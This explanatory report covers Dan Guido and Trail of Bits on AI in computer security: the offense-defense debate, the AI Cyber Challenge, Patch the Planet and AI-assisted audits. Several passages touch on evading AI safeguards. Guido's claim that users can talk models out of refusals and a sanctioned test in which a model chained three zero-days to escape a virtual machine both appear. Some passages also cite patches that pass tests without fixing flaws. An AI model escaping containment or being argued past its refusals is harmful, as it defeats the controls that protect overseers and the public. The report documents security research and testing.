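# Dan Guido and Trail of Bits on AI and computer security

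## Dan Guido's career and his views on attackers and defenders

Dan Guido is a computer security specialist and the co-founder and chief executive of Trail of Bits, a firm that researches software security and audits code for clients. Since 2023 he has argued publicly about whether artificial intelligence helps attackers or defenders more. The answer matters for whether governments should restrict powerful models and where companies should spend their security budgets.

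Guido studied computer science at New York University's engineering school. He belonged to a student-run security lab there and later taught vulnerability analysis, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. He investigated break-ins as part of the incident response team at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to RSA Conference's speaker profile *Dan Guido*, he also proposed and developed the Fed's central function for threat intelligence, the tracking of who attacks an organisation and how. The profile also mentions his research on mass malware, which found that the big campaigns relied on very few flaws.

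Guido founded Trail of Bits in 2012. The firm now has more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's *Dan Guido*. It reached the finals of the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge, both run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In 2023 it spun out iVerify, a tool that detects spyware on phones. The same year Guido became co-chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Technology Advisory Committee at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets. The committee advises the agency but does not make rules. Guido does not appear to have testified to Congress, and is not among the witnesses in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Microsoft, Securin, and More Cyber Leaders Testify on Using AI* (2025).

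Security specialists use a few terms more strictly than everyday speech does:

- A bug is any error in software, including a harmless one.
- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use.
- An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software's owner did not allow.
- A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists.
- Triage means deciding whether a reported bug is real, new and serious.
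- Fuzzing means running a program on masses of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail.
- Static analysis means searching code for flaws without running it.
- A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help.
- An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps.
- Prompt injection is text hidden in the data a model reads that the model then follows as an instruction.

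### The 2023 remarks to the CFTC

On 18 July 2023 Guido spoke to the advisory committee about AI and cyber threats. He later summarised the talk in *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, and his slides are in the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He placed himself between people who thought AI was magic and people who thought it useless. He argued that AI was a tool and that the useful question was which constraints on human work it removed.

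His first claim was that a mid-level practitioner could work at expert level with AI's help. He based this on his firm's experience, where models had turned compiled programs back into readable code, identified and triggered bugs, reasoned about how programs lay out memory, and spotted weak encryption. He gave no measurements. In a March 2026 article listed in tl;dr sec's *Dan Guido*, Guido and Clint Gibler reported that Trail of Bits auditors working with AI were finding 200 bugs a week "on the right engagements". This figure measures output on favourable jobs and doesn't show whether a mid-level auditor can now find what only an expert would have found. In 2023 Guido had identified the experiment that would settle this, a comparison of people of varying expertise working with language models.

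The second claim was about the kind of work AI does well. One slide charted tasks on two scales, from rewarding broad knowledge to requiring mastery, and from tolerating mistakes to demanding perfection. Documenting a function and writing a phishing email were at the easy end. Finding and exploiting a zero-day in iOS, the iPhone's operating system, was at the hard end, and Guido said AI was "not great at" it. According to another slide, AI "won't write an exploit for you", though it could speed up a person who was writing one. That was a fair account of the models of the time, and Guido quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 performed poorly at building exploits.

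It no longer holds for exploits in general. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that security researchers found several worrying bugs in the web programming language PHP in 2024 and left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI. AI has also made progress in proving code correct. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Guido's colleague Fredrik Dahlgren (2026) described an audit of the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran properly. He reported that over six months, AI agents built a set of analysis tools and produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library behave correctly. The tools also exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

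Neither case involves an iPhone, so neither tests Guido's example directly, but both undercut the reason he gave for it. On one of his own slides, Guido asked of any task, "Are mistakes acceptable, or easy to catch?" An exploit either runs or fails, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. A model can be wrong many times on such tasks, as long as a machine can easily reject the failures. Guido's chart had a scale for whether mistakes are acceptable but none for whether they are easy to catch, and much of the later progress came on tasks where mistakes are easy to catch.

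From the same reasoning he predicted which parts of the security business AI would upset first:

- Phishing defences would suffer because a model writes fluent, personal messages in any language and in any quantity.
- Bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would fill with plausible false reports that only a highly paid expert could see through.
- Antivirus and intrusion detection programs that look for known patterns would miss attacks that a model had reworded, since Guido regarded changing a signature as a translation problem.
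- Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, would weaken because it relies on style and models imitate style.

The evidence on these predictions is uneven. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. That fits the prediction about bounties, though the rise includes real bugs as well as junk. During and after the AI Cyber Challenge, effort also shifted from finding bugs to triaging them. Guido did not foresee at least one development in attribution, which is that an AI agent can leave a style of its own. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), analysts at Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, concluded in October 2026 that an intruder was probably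 an AI agent because each batch of commands came wrapped in machine-readable section headers.

Guido expected attackers to gain more in the near term, before defenders had rebuilt around the new tools. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard has since told Bronsdon (2026), in *Time to Exploit is Negative*, that the average time to exploit has fallen below zero, meaning that attacks on a vulnerability now begin, on average, before its disclosure. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can make the average negative, so the figure does not mean that most attacks come before the patch. Lorenc also has a commercial interest, since Chainguard sells ready-patched software components, but the change he reports is in the direction Guido predicted.

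His most contentious claim was that restricting models would not work. He titled one slide "Alignment will not save you". He used "alignment" narrowly to mean the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Guido argued that this training could not make a model forget the hacking techniques it had learned, and that users could talk a model out of its refusals. Anyone could also download a capable open model. The best at the time, Falcon-40B, came from the United Arab Emirates, beyond the reach of US regulation.

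In 2026 Anthropic tried a different kind of restriction by limiting who could use Claude Mythos, a model with strong bug-finding abilities. Wilson, Boileau and Gray (2026) remarked in *The Great Mythos Freakout of 2026* that everyone had an opinion about the model though almost nobody had used it. Guido was unimpressed by the excitement. He said on the podcast *The Archive* that 15 or 20 AI systems could already find an effectively unlimited number of bugs by the summer of the AI Cyber Challenge (transcribed in CEOInterviews, *Dan Guido on AI*). He added, "I think the challenge is what are we going to do about that?"

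If Guido is right about those systems, restricting access to one model cannot permanently keep attackers from using AI to find bugs. But a lab may only want to give defenders a stronger model some months before attackers have its equal, and Guido's argument from open models does not apply to that aim. How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders patch.

Finally, Guido asked for benchmarks that would compare language models with the best existing tools and with human experts on security work. Evaluations of the models in 2023 tested programming. He told the committee that the purpose was to eliminate surprise. The effort has fallen short of that goal so far. Whittaker writes that the speed at which AI finds and exploits bugs surprised many security people in 2026.

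### The case for defence

Guido gave his fullest recent statement in the same episode of *The Archive*, which was recorded in 2026, probably in the spring. CEOInterviews, a site that compiles transcripts of executive interviews, wrongly dates the appearance to April 2025. Guido discusses the "hype" over Mythos, which was a current topic in April 2026, when Wilson (2026) interviewed a professional hacker about it in *Mythos and 0day*. He also places the AI Cyber Challenge in "last summer", and its final took place in August 2025.

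Guido said that in the medium term the opportunity for defence is "way bigger than offense", because AI is good at matching patterns and companies own the data in which attacks show up as anomalies. A company that can feed all its data into an AI system, ideally in some structured form, will become far better at spotting them. An outside attacker has no comparable record of what is normal inside the company.

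This is more consistent with the 2023 remarks than it first seems. Guido's closing slide for the CFTC already included the line "With investment, defense may benefit more from AI", under a heading that called AI a systemic threat. His old pessimism about antivirus is also compatible with his new optimism about detection. Antivirus signatures describe known attacks, so an attacker can rewrite an attack until it no longer matches. A model of a company's ordinary traffic is harder to evade because the attacker has to imitate traffic he has mostly not seen.

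In 2023 Guido used an iOS zero-day as an example of what AI could not manage, but in 2026 he expected AI to spread zero-day attacks widely. In a passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dan Guido on cybersecurity*, he said that only a small number of companies are "truly targeted" with zero-days today, a point he credited to the security executive Alex Stamos. Everyone else falls to reused passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking staff). But as flaws and exploits multiply, he expected many more companies to face zero-days within twelve months, and said none of them were prepared.

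The record theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much damage ordinary methods still do. Trail of Bits (2026), recounting Binance's own report, said the theft involved social engineering, stolen credentials and the misuse of an internal AI tool. The theft also shows a limit of the argument from data, because holding the data helps a defender only if someone watches the right part of it. The attacker obtained valid signatures and used some of them to gain standing authority over a wallet. Trail of Bits warned that an organisation watching only transfers and changes of ownership could miss such a grant of authority until the money moved.

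### Patching speed and the lack of a single answer

Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks defenders will not catch up with attackers on their present course. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) argues that failure does more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's automated pipeline launches a thousand exploits and 997 fail, the attacker still succeeds with the other three. A defender who installs one bad patch may take down payroll, and one misjudged attempt to contain an intruder may take down a hospital. So attackers adopt AI as fast as computing power and imagination allow, while defenders wait for change control, compliance reviews, procurement and "twelve people in four time zones" to agree. An attacker can run an autonomous agent inside a company's network without asking anyone, but the company cannot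 let the same agent rewrite its firewall rules in real time.

Guido and Ellis are partly talking about different steps, since Guido's argument is about detecting an attack and Ellis's is about responding to it. Both could be right, in which case companies would get much better at detecting attacks but not at stopping them. Guido's conclusion follows only if detection leads to a response quick enough to matter, which he did not address in the passage on defence.

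Ellis also objects to Guido's premise about data. He writes that Chinese state hackers such as Salt Typhoon persist in the firmware of forgotten routers and in operating systems kept running to support middleware whose vendor went out of business years ago. Such systems rarely produce the structured records that Guido's argument needs. The advantage Guido describes requires an organisation to know what systems it owns, and many organisations don't know this.

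In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments from earlier literature that attackers have the edge and nine that defenders do, then asked how different levels of AI progress would change each. Guido's point appears among the defenders' advantages, as the ability to observe their own networks. The attackers' advantages include Ellis's point, as defenders' greater bureaucracy and need for reliability. Lohn found that AI strengthens some of these asymmetries, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged, and he called his judgements on individual items preliminary.

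Part of the trouble is that "balance" can mean the money each side spends, the damage done, the chance of war or the daily nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. The answer also depends on the defender. Lohn notes that large organisations, unlike small ones, can pay for skilled teams around the clock. The company in Guido's example, with all its data gathered and ready for analysis, sounds much more like a large one.

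### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws that Calif had learned to exploit were a hard test of these arguments. About 70% of websites run on PHP. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the two vulnerabilities, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server remotely without logging in, and that both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Calif told the PHP Foundation about them, and a months-long disclosure process followed. The plan was to get fixes quietly to the largest web hosts before publishing them.

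Details leaked before the planned release, and the Foundation published emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that some sites shut down in advance and describes the embargo as broken, while Whittaker judges that it "largely held". The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because these flaws were hard to exploit even for someone who knew they existed. Still, Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and Whittaker cites Amazon as having seen some exploitation before the embargo lifted.

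The feared wave of mass break-ins had not come by 27 October, when Alspach reviewed the evidence, and on 30 October Whittaker called it largely averted. The attacks that did occur were smaller and harder to measure. The best public evidence came from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who runs honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that on 24 October these servers recorded 35 commands that intruders had run through the PHP flaw. Karimi warned that his set-up favoured the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how often it works elsewhere. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited, without naming victims, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

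Reports of real victims are less certain. Unit 42 said intruders had used the flaws against a European government body and reached password hashes within two hours, but it later withdrew its claim that they got in through PHP2Shell. The Israeli security company Dream said attackers had used a chain of flaws to take full control of 25 servers, some linked to the US government. Corvin (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* and blamed hackers linked to China. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

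The episode supports Guido's views only in part. Attackers used a zero-day against software found on most of the web, the kind of spread he forecast. But on Whittaker's account, the main protection was a group of people who kept a secret long enough for the big hosts to patch. Anomaly detection on company data had little to do with it. The episode is also awkward for Ellis's view that slow coordination handicaps defenders, because here coordination gave them a head start. His worry applies better to servers outside that group, many of which still ran outdated versions of PHP when the fixes appeared. Whittaker expected the patching to go on for some time. Those who had patched had more to do in November, when Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a new flaw that reopened the route. By interrupting PHP as it overwrote a user's session data,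 an attacker could again run code on the server.

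## Finding and patching bugs in open-source software

Trail of Bits has tried two ways of using AI to find and patch bugs faster. For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, it built a cyber reasoning system called Buttercup. Since June 2026 its engineers have used OpenAI's models to find bugs in open-source projects and write the fixes. In Trail of Bits (2024), Guido said he entered the contest because the amount of software keeps growing and the number of security engineers has not kept up.

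### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's research agency for health. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in well-known open-source programs written in C or Java. Each team's system had to find a vulnerability, prove that it existed and patch it, and nobody could intervene while the system ran. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the rules and analyse the results using the organisers' data. Several of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won, but they checked their account with the organisers and other finalists.

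A system could submit four kinds of work:

- A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the vulnerability and kept the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct verdict on whether a static analysis warning was real earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A bundle linking the proof, patch and warning for the same vulnerability earned up to 7 points, and a wrong link could cost as much.

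The points for a proof, patch or verdict fell over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline. According to Team Atlanta, the organisers also multiplied each team's score on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6% of its points, and at 40% about 13%. Teams therefore lost little for an occasional mistake but could lose many points by submitting guesses in bulk.

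### How Buttercup handles a bug

Michael Brown led the Buttercup team and designed the system with Ian Smith. Suppose a C program copies part of an incoming file into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Going by Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* and the team's talk, Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the system would deal with it like this:

1. Buttercup builds the program with and without sanitizers, which are added checks that stop the program when it does something illegal, such as writing outside its memory.
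2. It starts fuzzing. Random inputs rarely look enough like a real file to reach the faulty code, so a language model reads the surrounding code and writes scripts that generate better ones. Other model tasks aim at functions that the fuzzer has barely reached, or try to trigger a vulnerability directly. Ronald Eytchison led this part.
3. One input overflows the memory block and a sanitizer stops the program. Buttercup saves the input as a proof of vulnerability. It then groups it with other crashes that have a similar stack trace, the list of functions that were running at the time.
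4. Static analysis tools build an index of the program's functions and data types. The models can query this index instead of reading the whole codebase.
5. Several agents write a patch. They work out the root cause, choose a way to fix it and produce replacement code. Riccardo Schirone led this part.
6. Buttercup rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing inputs and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, another agent examines the failure and sends the work back for another attempt.
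7. Once a patch passes, Buttercup submits it. Any other crash that the same patch prevents counts as the same vulnerability, which cuts down on duplicates.

The team gave language models only narrow jobs in this process. Brown explained why on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He said models did badly when asked to read code and name an input that would crash it, while fuzzers were good at this but slow. So the team kept the fuzzers and used models to speed them up. Patching was different because no good conventional tool existed, but even there the team gave each agent a small problem, plenty of context and tools to check its output. Brown said it was "way too much to ask" a model to find, prove and fix every vulnerability in a program without a mistake.

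Brown had expected patching to be much harder for the models than it was. He cautioned that these open-source programs were probably in the models' training data.

The results also support using language models to help search for vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities under laboratory conditions, and the fuzzers found 34. Six of the seven finalists, including Buttercup, each found between 7 and 16 that these fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these additional finds to language models, which could work out complicated file formats and follow the logic that determines whether a piece of code runs.

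### The contest results

In the August 2024 semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of model queries per challenge. Buttercup finished in the top 7 of 39 teams, according to Trail of Bits (2024), though Zhang and colleagues count 42. Buttercup was the first system to patch a vulnerability in the web server nginx. Trail of Bits then rebuilt it almost from scratch for the final, which allowed far more time and money.

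Reliability problems nearly ruined that work. In the first practice round, Buttercup did better than any other system and used about $1,000 of a $30,000 budget. In the second, an overly long filename crashed the component that searches for vulnerabilities, and Buttercup stopped after 3 of 18 challenges. When the team reran the round later, it succeeded on all of them. In the third round, it found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges.

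The final took place in the summer of 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August. Trail of Bits came second and received $3 million, though Guido has since said that his firm "won" the contest. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 of them.

The firm's figure of about 90% accuracy covers every kind of submission. The official scoreboard in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists it as 89.33%. Buttercup was less accurate on patches alone, with 19 of 24 correct (79%).

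The table compares the three prize winners. The numbers of correct proofs and patches are calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. Each cost is a team's total spending divided by its number of correct proofs or patches.

| Team | Points | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending | Cost per proof | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $2,400 | $3,330 |
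| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $1,410 | $2,080 |
| Theori | 210.68 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $940 | $1,590 |

Theori found and patched slightly more than Trail of Bits and spent less, but it came third because most of its patches were wrong. Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had about 227 points to Trail of Bits's 220, and the penalty took away 16 of Theori's points. Trail of Bits called its own efficiency remarkable, and it did spend much less per patch than Team Atlanta, though more than Theori.

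The $39,600 consists of $21,100 for model queries and $18,500 for cloud computing during the scored round, out of a budget of $135,000. The cost per patch in the table therefore covers only running the finished system. It excludes the salaries of the people who built Buttercup (19 engineers for the semifinal version alone) and the cost of development, for which DARPA had given the firm $1 million before the semifinal and $2 million after it.

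Buttercup may also have cost less partly because it stopped working partway through the final. It made no further progress after the third of seven phases, and Theori's system made none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the trigger was probably a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. They can't be sure, because the teams uploaded only some of their logs. Buttercup might have cost more and scored more if it had kept working.

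Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities. DARPA's average cost of $152 per task includes every kind of successful submission, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

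The most serious technical problem in the contest was that a patch could stop the crash and pass every test without properly fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities to two general patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and had experts read the patches that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's. Some patches put a fixed limit on a loop instead of correcting the error that made it run forever. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

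Newer models are better at this, but the problem remains. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, tested ten newer set-ups on 63 crashes from the final. The best one patched about 71% correctly, or about 45 crashes (Vaughan, *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, 2026). That is slightly more than the number of planted vulnerabilities that the seven finalists together patched in the contest, but the newer agents had an easier job because they didn't have to find the crashing inputs themselves.

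Other tests have been less encouraging. *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (EnGenious, 2026) reports that the security company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six known vulnerabilities, and more than half did not fully fix the flaw. Six vulnerabilities is a small sample, so the exact rate may not apply to others. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, on its benchmark, counting a patch as correct whenever the crash stopped inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. About a quarter of the fixes were developers' patches that the model had memorised, which supports Brown's caution about training data.

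### The open-source release

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. The competition version of Buttercup needed a cluster of cloud machines, so the team spent a month making a separate version for ordinary computers. This version needs at least 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of free disk space and a paid account with a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It works best on Linux and only partly works on recent Macs. It can only test programs that are set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

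Trail of Bits does not maintain the two competition versions. It promised to keep improving the laptop version, and Brown said on the podcast that the firm would spend a significant part of its prize money on this. He described the code as actively maintained. He was probably speaking in September 2025, because he said the code had been out for about a month, though OpenSSF published the episode in February 2026. The firm still offered Buttercup for download in June 2026, but that does not show that anyone was still updating it.

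### Patch the Planet

By then Trail of Bits had moved on to stronger models and brought people back into the process. On 22 June 2026 it and OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, which helps the maintainers of open-source projects find and fix bugs. Each project starts with a conversation about what its maintainers need. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand and write patches. The maintainers decide what to accept.

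In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including the download tool cURL and the programming languages Python and Go. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that they submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 issues. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests by the time of the announcement. These figures exclude private reports.

The counts include security fixes as well as pull requests that added tests, automatic security scans or features that maintainers had wanted for a while. The firm's public list, Trail of Bits (2026), also includes eight merged fixes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote themselves after private reports from the firm.

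The week's most striking result was a fuzzing setup for zlib, a widely used compression library. GPT-5.5-Cyber built it in less than a day, according to a field report listed among Benjamin Samuels's publications at Trail of Bits. The setup included several builds of the library, a collection of starting inputs, and test programs for about a dozen entry points. One test program simulated an operating system under strain to reach states that earlier tests had missed. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to build the setup by hand, but nobody ran that comparison.

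Trail of Bits writes that the model had a narrow goal and no instructions on how to reach it, whereas OpenAI writes that engineers ran the model repeatedly, set the objectives and refined the prompts. In both accounts, the model did more of the work than models had in Buttercup. In 2025 engineers designed the fuzzing system and gave models small jobs inside it, but a year later a model could put together much of the system itself.

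The engineers also used models to look for variants of old vulnerabilities. One pipeline extracts the patterns behind publicly recorded flaws and searches other projects for the same mistakes. Other agents then filter out duplicates and likely false reports before an engineer looks at the rest. The engineers also gave the same input to several cryptographic libraries that should behave identically. Different results suggest a bug in at least one library. Outside researchers work under the initiative too. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the PHP2Shell flaws, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026.

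By early November the initiative covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues, according to Trail of Bits. Maintainers had merged patches for 472 of these, or 23%. Another 207 patches were waiting for a decision, and 1,376 issues had no patch yet. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* says the total includes reports that people closed during triage, so 2,055 somewhat overstates the number of real bugs.

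By August, the public tally had reached 2,036 issues and 466 merged patches. It grew by only 19 issues and six merged patches in the following months, though private reports may account for some of the apparent slowdown. The initiative exists to provide patches, but two-thirds of the issues were still waiting for one.

### Triage

In a conference talk, *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)*, Guido (2026) said that an unnamed AI lab sends his firm hundreds of AI-found bugs a week. The lab reviews the bugs first and sends only those it rates high or critical. Guido said that fewer than half survive his firm's triage.

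He broke down the losses as 10% that nobody can reproduce, 10% that are false, 20% that someone has already patched and 15% that drop from critical to medium severity. If these groups don't overlap, a batch of 200 findings works out as follows:

| Result of triage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not reproducible | 20 |
| False | 20 |
| Already patched | 40 |
| Real and unpatched, but downgraded | 30 |
| Real and unpatched, keeping their rating | 90 |

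So 120 of the 200 are real and unpatched, and 90 of those are as serious as the lab thought. Those 90 are 45% of the batch, which fits Guido's "less than half".

Trail of Bits runs an automatic first check on each finding. It fetches the latest version of the code, tries to reproduce the bug, looks for an existing patch and removes duplicates. Checking the batch costs $1,000, at about $5 a finding, or about $11 for each of the 90 that keep their rating. The check can identify the 60 findings that are already patched or can't be reproduced, but it can't determine how much the others matter.

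Guido thinks that judging whether a bug is exploitable is the expensive part, and that it still needs people. The answer depends on facts outside the code. A flaw in how a program reads image files is urgent if a company accepts images from strangers, but may hardly matter if the program opens only files the company made itself. The reviewer has to know how the client runs the software, which attackers it worries about and whether the bug could be combined with others in an attack. Guido said that models overstate severity and are "really bad at exploitability testing".

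His example was cURL, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had fixed about 300 flaws in under a year using various tools. Claude Mythos then reported five more, all high or critical by Guido's account. Stenberg dismissed four as false or duplicates and rated the fifth low. Guido has a commercial interest in this argument, since his firm sells expert judgement. But a maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits had a similar complaint about AI-generated reports from other people, which were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

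Guido listed combining bugs into an attack among the jobs for human experts, but a newer model has since done it. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain it. The model escaped three times, and the third time it found three zero-days and chained them into a working exploit. A working exploit is better evidence than a severity rating because it proves that an attacker can use the flaw, at least in the test set-up, though not that a particular company is exposed.

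Some of that missing knowledge can be written down. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced the number of false findings. This suggests that models misjudge bugs partly because they lack information about the project. A model given a full description of a client's systems might do much better than those Guido described, though Ellis's point about forgotten systems suggests that many companies could not supply one.

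The firm draws on this experience to advise maintainers who receive too many AI-generated reports. Removing duplicates is the easiest part, and simple AI tools do it well if they compare the affected lines of code with those in open reports. To reduce false reports and inflated severity ratings, the firm recommends that maintainers write down what the project protects against, what it doesn't, and what counts as a serious flaw. It also recommends linking to these documents from a file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions. Researchers who use AI can then filter out bad reports before sending them.

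## Auditing clients' code with language models

In a code audit, a client pays Trail of Bits to look for vulnerabilities before attackers find them. The firm first tried a language model on this work in late 2022 and decided the model wasn't ready. By 2026 Guido had rebuilt the company around these models, and AI was the first to find about a fifth of the bugs the firm reported to clients.

### The Toucan pilot

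Toucan was a four-month pilot that brought OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, into audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The contracts in the pilot used Solidity, the main language of the Ethereum blockchain. Trail of Bits described the pilot in *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023). Riccardo Schirone, one of the writers, later led the patching part of Buttercup, according to his author page at Trail of Bits.

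The team wanted Codex to catch mistakes that static analysis misses because they depend on what a contract is for. An auditor could write a chain of questions, and Toucan sent them to the model with an explanation of the concept, some examples and details of the contract. For ownership, the chain went roughly like this:

1. Can a call to any function change the contract's owner?
2. If so, who can make that call successfully?
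3. Can someone who isn't the current owner make it?

A yes to the last question counted as a finding, because a stranger might then be able to take over the contract. The team also tested for integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one.

| Test | Small examples | Larger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Change of ownership | Passed 6 of 7 | 15 reports from 8 programs, 4 of them false |
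| Integer overflow | Correct on 10 of 11, with 1 false report | 12 reports from 5 contracts, 6 of them false |

Some of the false reports were hallucinations, in which Codex described something that wasn't in the code. Codex got good results on small examples, but minor changes to an example usually made the prompt fail, and some of the examples may have been in the model's training data. Codex often ignored comparisons such as "equal to" or "less than" and guessed from the names of functions and variables instead, and it tended to answer yes.

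Codex did worst on re-entrancy, a flaw in which a contract calls another program before updating its own records. The other program can then call back and, for example, withdraw the same money twice. The model could describe the attack in words but did poorly at recognising it, even in simple tests.

The team then tried something less ambitious, using Codex to filter out false warnings from static analysis tools like Slither, the firm's own tool for Solidity. That failed too. GPT-4 came out a few days before the team published, so they quickly tried it by hand. It was considerably better than GPT-3.5 but couldn't follow re-entrancy across several functions, and it was worse than Codex at understanding overflow. Both models failed a test that the firm sometimes gave to job applicants, though GPT-4 came closer.

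An auditor using Toucan would have had to check every report and then read the code anyway, since nobody could predict where the model would go wrong. The team did not present this as a scientific study, and admitted that one or two better prompts might have made the project work. They saw one promising use, in languages with no analysis tools, where an imperfect model could be much better than nothing.

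The firm remained cautious for some time. Trail of Bits' *Evaluating Solidity support in AI coding assistants* (2024) warned that contracts written with AI help had several errors, because the AI handled familiar patterns well but unusual requirements badly. In November 2025 the firm released a connector that lets models run Slither, listed in its *2025 Year in Review*. A model with this tool can look up facts about a contract that Codex had to guess.

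The models also improved a great deal. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that ten coding agents attempted twelve Solidity challenges designed for human developers. Only GPT-5.5 finished, and its fastest run took 40 minutes. It ran in a newer OpenAI product, also called Codex. The challenges were course exercises with a definite finish, so they are easier to score than an audit, where nobody knows in advance how many flaws the code has.

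### Reorganising the firm

Guido announced in 2025 that the firm would use AI in all its work. He told O’Reilly, the technology publisher, that about 5% of the staff were with him, 20% actively resisted and the other 75% went along in public while hoping the idea would pass. Guido described what he did next in a post that the security newsletter tl;dr sec published on 31 March 2026. He distinguished three levels of adoption:

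- In an AI-assisted company, people use a chatbot for tasks such as drafting emails, and the company otherwise works as before.
- An AI-augmented company redesigns parts of its work. An agent might do the first pass of a code review and a person the second.
- An AI-native company organises everything on the assumption that agents will take part, and it records its expertise in a form that agents can use.

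Guido wanted the third. He thought the main obstacle was psychological, and he designed each step around a reason that experts give for rejecting machines:

1. The firm chose one agent to support, Anthropic's Claude Code, and gave everyone settings that it knew would work. Guido cites research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, even though it still beat the human forecaster. He wanted people's first attempts to go well.
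2. It wrote a handbook that says which tools staff may use on which data, and why. Auditors could not use the Cursor editor on client code, for example, except in blockchain work. This was meant to reduce the distrust people feel when they can't see how a machine works.
3. It drew up a ladder of AI skills, from level zero to level three, with separate expectations for auditors, engineers, sales staff and project managers. An auditor at level three runs agents that analyse a whole codebase and draft findings. Guido's target here was experts' habit of overrating their own judgement, since a published ladder makes it harder to claim to be good enough already.
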